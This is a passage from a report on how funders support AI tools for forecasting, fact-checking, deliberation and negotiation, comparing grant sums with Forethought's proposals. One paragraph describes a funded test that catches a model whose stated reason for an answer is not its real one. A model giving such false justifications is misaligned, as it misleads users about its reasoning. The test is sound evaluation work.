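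Community Notes took longer than that, even though Twitter owned the platform and had a dedicated team. The pilot opened in January 2021, and Twitter began showing notes to users worldwide almost two years later, in December 2022. An outsider starting from a sketch would have to find money, build the tool and persuade somebody to distribute it. So the many prototypes and blanks beside Forethought's name are still weak evidence about whether the sketches will work.

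Finnveden's lists are almost three years old, so they can be judged more fairly. Most of the ideas people have built from them are ones that AI companies, forecasters or lawmakers already had reasons to pursue. No such group had an obvious reason to take on the AI version of GiveWell, and nobody has yet.

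## What funders paid for and what they left out

Finnveden had substantial input into Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, and Cotton-Barratt, Gooen and Turan were among those who made suggestions. Coefficient Giving planned to spend about $8–10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. Applications closed on 6 February 2026. Nineteen days later, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its forecasting programme and expected to fund fewer of the proposals than planned.

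### A call that resembled the lists

Under forecasting, the call invited AI forecasters, scenario tools, programs that build quantitative models, and the automatic question-writing that Finnveden had recommended. Under sound reasoning, it invited fact-checkers, tools that trace a claim to its first source, context notes for platforms other than X, and argument analysers. One suggested tool would read a debate and propose bets for the two sides. In the town with the bad water, it might propose that farmers and households bet on the nitrate level in a particular well next June.

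Coefficient Giving also wanted tests of AI models. In one, a tester asks a model to justify an answer, then changes the factor the model cited. If a model says it prefers one treatment plant because of the price, but still prefers that plant after the tester doubles the price, the stated reason probably wasn't the real one.

The examples did not include personal advisers, negotiators or confidential auditors. Coefficient Giving was also much less sure of its ideas on sound reasoning than of those on forecasting, and expected to fund more forecasting projects.

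Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund has been inactive since 30 March 2026, only two years after *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) announced forecasting as an official focus area with two full-time staff. Coefficient Giving doesn't explain the closure on the fund's page, but it says it still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, such as the one for transformative AI. It also still offers some funding in the wider subject. *Coefficient Giving* (CSDE, 2026), a March 2026 notice on a University of Washington website, advertises its funding for courses, fellowships and conferences and includes "AI for epistemics" among the topics.

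### Most of the forecasting money went to people

Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, the same funder had already spent at least $15 million on forecasting. Its *Sage Software Tools for Forecasting* lists $10.08 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute and $550,000 for Sage, which makes software for recording predictions. Most of the money went to forecasting research or to platforms where people make forecasts.

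The grants clearly for AI were much smaller. The start-up Mantic got $610,000 to improve language models' forecasts and apply them to AI governance, according to Open Philanthropy's *Mantic AI Forecasting Research*. FutureSearch got $356,000 in May 2025 to automate the writing of forecasting questions, with the results free to the public. The funder's reason was that a lack of questions holds back the wider use of forecasting tools, according to *FutureSearch — Forecasting Question Automation*, Longterm Wiki's copy of the grant record.

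Open Philanthropy made two more grants for a different purpose. It gave $532,400 for contests between language models and people (*Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments*) and $100,000 for a test of language models (*Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark*). Both grants came from a call for ways to measure what AI agents can do on important real-world tasks. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying at least partly to learn how capable AI is, which is Finnveden's indirect strategy. The same seems true of its *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems* built from language models, which closed in May 2024 after $2 million in grants for forecasts about AI rather than by AI.

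The Foresight Institute runs a smaller programme. Its *Request for Proposals* covers open-source research assistants and automated forecasting, and its *Automating research and forecasting* lists Metaculus and a Cambridge team building a forecasting bot among earlier projects. According to *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*, grants range from $10,000 to over $300,000, but this area shares a yearly pool of $4.5–5.5 million with computer security, neurotechnology and safe interaction between AI systems.

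### Other tools

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows how the fund divided $34.33 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Metaculus got $750,000 and Sage got $170,000. Four groups interested in public deliberation or in bringing people's values into AI got a combined $523,000. These grants were all general support, so the recipients could spend the money on staff or rent as well as on tools.

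OpenAI paid $100,000 to each of the ten teams in its 2023 programme on democratic input. The Future of Life Foundation's fellowship had 30 fellows, according to Longterm Wiki, so stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 would have cost between $750,000 and $1.5 million. The fellowship covered many kinds of tool. The foundation also put about $200,000 into a contest on the epistemic stack, which funded source tracing and argument analysis.

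ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has the largest budgets for work close to anything on the lists. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to check what AI systems propose against mathematical models of the world. This is close to the "open agency" design that Turan and colleagues wanted to build in small steps, and David Dalrymple, the researcher behind that design, went on to direct the programme. A newer ARIA programme, Scaling Trust, has about £50 million to enable AI agents to negotiate with one another and verify what they are told. It supports the technical groundwork for Forethought's negotiators and auditors more than finished tools that a town council could use.

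The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* also covers work close to negotiation, but it accepts only research proposals. The foundation's *What would success look like?* (2025) reports that participants at its 2025 summer retreat asked for more demonstrations of AI bargaining tools that are directly useful to people.

This table groups the funding by type of tool. The totals are minimums, and the grouping is rough because so many grants were for general support.

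| Type of tool | Known money, 2022 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Forecasting, by people or unspecified | About $14.5 million: Forecasting Research Institute $10.08 million, Metaculus $3.5 million, Sage $720,000, Swift Centre $200,000 |
| Forecasting, clearly by AI | About $1.6 million: Mantic, Metaculus's AI tournaments, FutureSearch, a benchmark |
| Facilitation and public input | About $1.5 million: OpenAI's ten teams $1 million, AI & Democracy Foundation $195,000, Meaning Alignment Institute $149,000, Plurality Institute $100,000, Odyssean Institute $79,000 |
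| Source tracing and argument analysis | About $200,000 in prizes, plus part of Coefficient Giving's reduced call |
| Tests of AI honesty | Part of the same call |
| Negotiation and verifying agreements | Part of ARIA's £50 million |
| Personal advice | None known |
| Laws against AI persuasion | None known |

The money from the cut-back call is the biggest unknown, because Coefficient Giving didn't say in its update how much would remain. If most of the planned $8–10 million had gone ahead, it would have been several times the combined total of everything else in the table for AI forecasting, source tracing and argument analysis.

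AI companies also pay for general safety tests. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million, set up in late 2023 with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. Its stated aims are to make AI models safer and to evaluate them independently, without singling out flattery or bias. Groups that campaign for AI laws also get money, but they aren't known for seeking a law against chatbots telling each voter something different.

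### Did funders leave gaps to the market?

In its call, Coefficient Giving expected AI companies to reduce invented citations and gross factual errors on their own, and wanted to pay for work on problems they would neglect. The clearest example was flattery, because mild flattery often makes users more satisfied.

The call included forecasting, although by that reasoning it should have been a low priority. Investors were already interested in it, and Coefficient Giving thought general models might match superforecasters before 2030 even without special training. The call sought tools that connect forecasts to decisions, for example by choosing the right questions and explaining the reasoning to a minister, as well as accurate forecasters. It set a high bar for new accuracy tests because several already existed.

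The market better explains the gap in personal advice, because ordinary chatbots already do much of that job. It might also explain the gap in tools that negotiate or settle contract disputes, because Forethought expects businesses to pay for them. The call invited "arbitrators", but described them as tools that help opposing sides of a debate communicate. It doesn't mention AI that negotiates or rules on contracts, so the market explanation for those tools is an inference.

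### Or did nobody apply?

EA Funds, which pools donations and makes small grants, argues that organisations able to use money are scarcer than money. Its Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total and averaging roughly $42,000. Anyone could apply for almost anything related to the long-term future. EA Funds doesn't break the total down by subject, so it isn't clear how many applicants wanted to build reasoning tools.

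The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures are more informative because they show how each panel of evaluators voted. The main panel assigned $665,000 to Metaculus and nothing to Sage or the four groups working on deliberation and values. Those five groups got all their grants from two smaller panels, which the fund set up to look for projects on freedom and fairness. So they had applied, and the main panel chose not to fund them. But the panels' members discussed the applications, and some may have held back because they expected a colleague to fund these groups.

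Timing may have affected funding for negotiators and auditors. Coefficient Giving's call closed four days before Forethought published its sketch of scenario planning, and about two months before the sketches of coordination tools. A team inspired by the later sketches would have had to seek funding elsewhere.

Legal form is another obstacle, because many people who build software start a firm. Coefficient Giving set a higher bar for companies than for non-profits, though Mantic and FutureSearch are both companies. *Closing the LTFF*, in which one of the fund's managers explains why they are leaving, says that many of the most exciting grants carried the most legal risk, for example grants to individuals or for-profit firms.

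### Hard to measure, or dangerous to build

Difficulty of measurement seems to explain Coefficient Giving's choices well. A grantee can score a forecaster on hundreds of questions within a year. A grantee working on context notes could show within two years that the notes were accurate, but probably not that politicians had started to mislead people less. Coefficient Giving planned to judge proposals partly by how likely they were to succeed, which favours projects whose success is easy to recognise.

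Ease of scoring explains much less about the Survival and Flourishing Fund's choices. The fund gave $1.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and $2.0 million to the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI. Neither produces anything as easy to score as a forecast. A panel willing to make those grants could have funded a mediator or a guardian angel if it had thought the idea important enough.

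Fear of misuse also shaped Coefficient Giving's call. The staff worried that the projects might speed up AI in general by producing training data or tempting developers to chase scores. They still judged the net effect likely to be good, partly because the sums were modest, though that argument would be weaker for a programme ten times the size.

The funders also wrote the call to avoid encouraging abilities with "agentic or deceptive potential". An AI delegate acts on someone's behalf and has to keep secrets in a negotiation, so Forethought's negotiator would have fit the call poorly, however good its safeguards.

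### Different ideas of what would help

Coefficient Giving's forecasting team cared mainly about decisions by lawmakers, senior officials, company executives and scientists working on risky technology. It hoped to reduce the chance of a catastrophic mistake under time pressure. This reasoning is close to Finnveden's argument about unforced errors, and it gives little reason to fund an adviser that helps ordinary people choose what to read.

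The Survival and Flourishing Fund has come closer to Engelbart's goal. Its 2026 plans include $2–4 million for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", partly so that people can keep pace with AI. It mentions paper and eyeglasses as early examples, which would leave room for software. But *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), a forum post inviting applications, suggests mostly biological projects, including brain interfaces and gene editing. The fund expected to announce the winners by the end of November 2026.

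The funders' theories of change seem to explain what they funded and what they left out better than any other single reason. Coefficient Giving paid for forecasting because it already believed that powerful people need better predictions. OpenAI paid for public deliberation because it wanted ways for the public to help govern AI. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, only the panels focused on freedom or fairness funded deliberation. No funder with a large budget appears to have adopted Forethought's hope that easy checking will make public figures more honest.

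### How far the money is from 30%

Forethought recommended that about 30% of people working on existential risk focus on AI tools that reduce it, including automated safety research and virus screening. Funders report dollars instead of people, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round is the easiest to compare with this recommendation because its recipients are public.

Metaculus, Sage and the four deliberation and values groups received $1.44 million, about 4% of the round. Adding SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA and received $1.5 million, raises the share to about 9%. Reaching 30% would have taken $10.3 million. The share on Forethought's definition is probably higher, because some other recipients may use AI to speed up safety research. The share for tools that help people reason is close to the 5% that one forum reader preferred. Vaintrob guessed that reaching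 30% would take about a fivefold increase, which implies a starting share near 6%.

One round from one donor can't represent the whole field. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classifies about $29 million of the round as AI funding, and the fund's priorities change each year with its evaluators. Coefficient Giving's planned call alone was worth about six times the $1.44 million.

More money may be coming. EA Funds cites an estimate that people who got rich from AI could intend to give away $37–100 billion a year, and it expects organisations to become the bottleneck. It has started the Transformative AI Fund, a successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, with about $1 million. The new fund's stated scope includes forecasting but doesn't mention tools for fact-checking or negotiation.

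The new fund's managers also doubt that funders should start by deciding what ought to exist and then look for someone to build it, as most of the agendas do. They think this is fine for ideas someone already has in mind, but that open applications bring in projects nobody thought to request. A team with a plan for a confidential auditor could apply without waiting for a call that names one. The fund's grants will typically be below $150,000, which is enough for a prototype that reads a few farms' fertiliser records but probably not for secure hardware that both the farmers and the households would trust.
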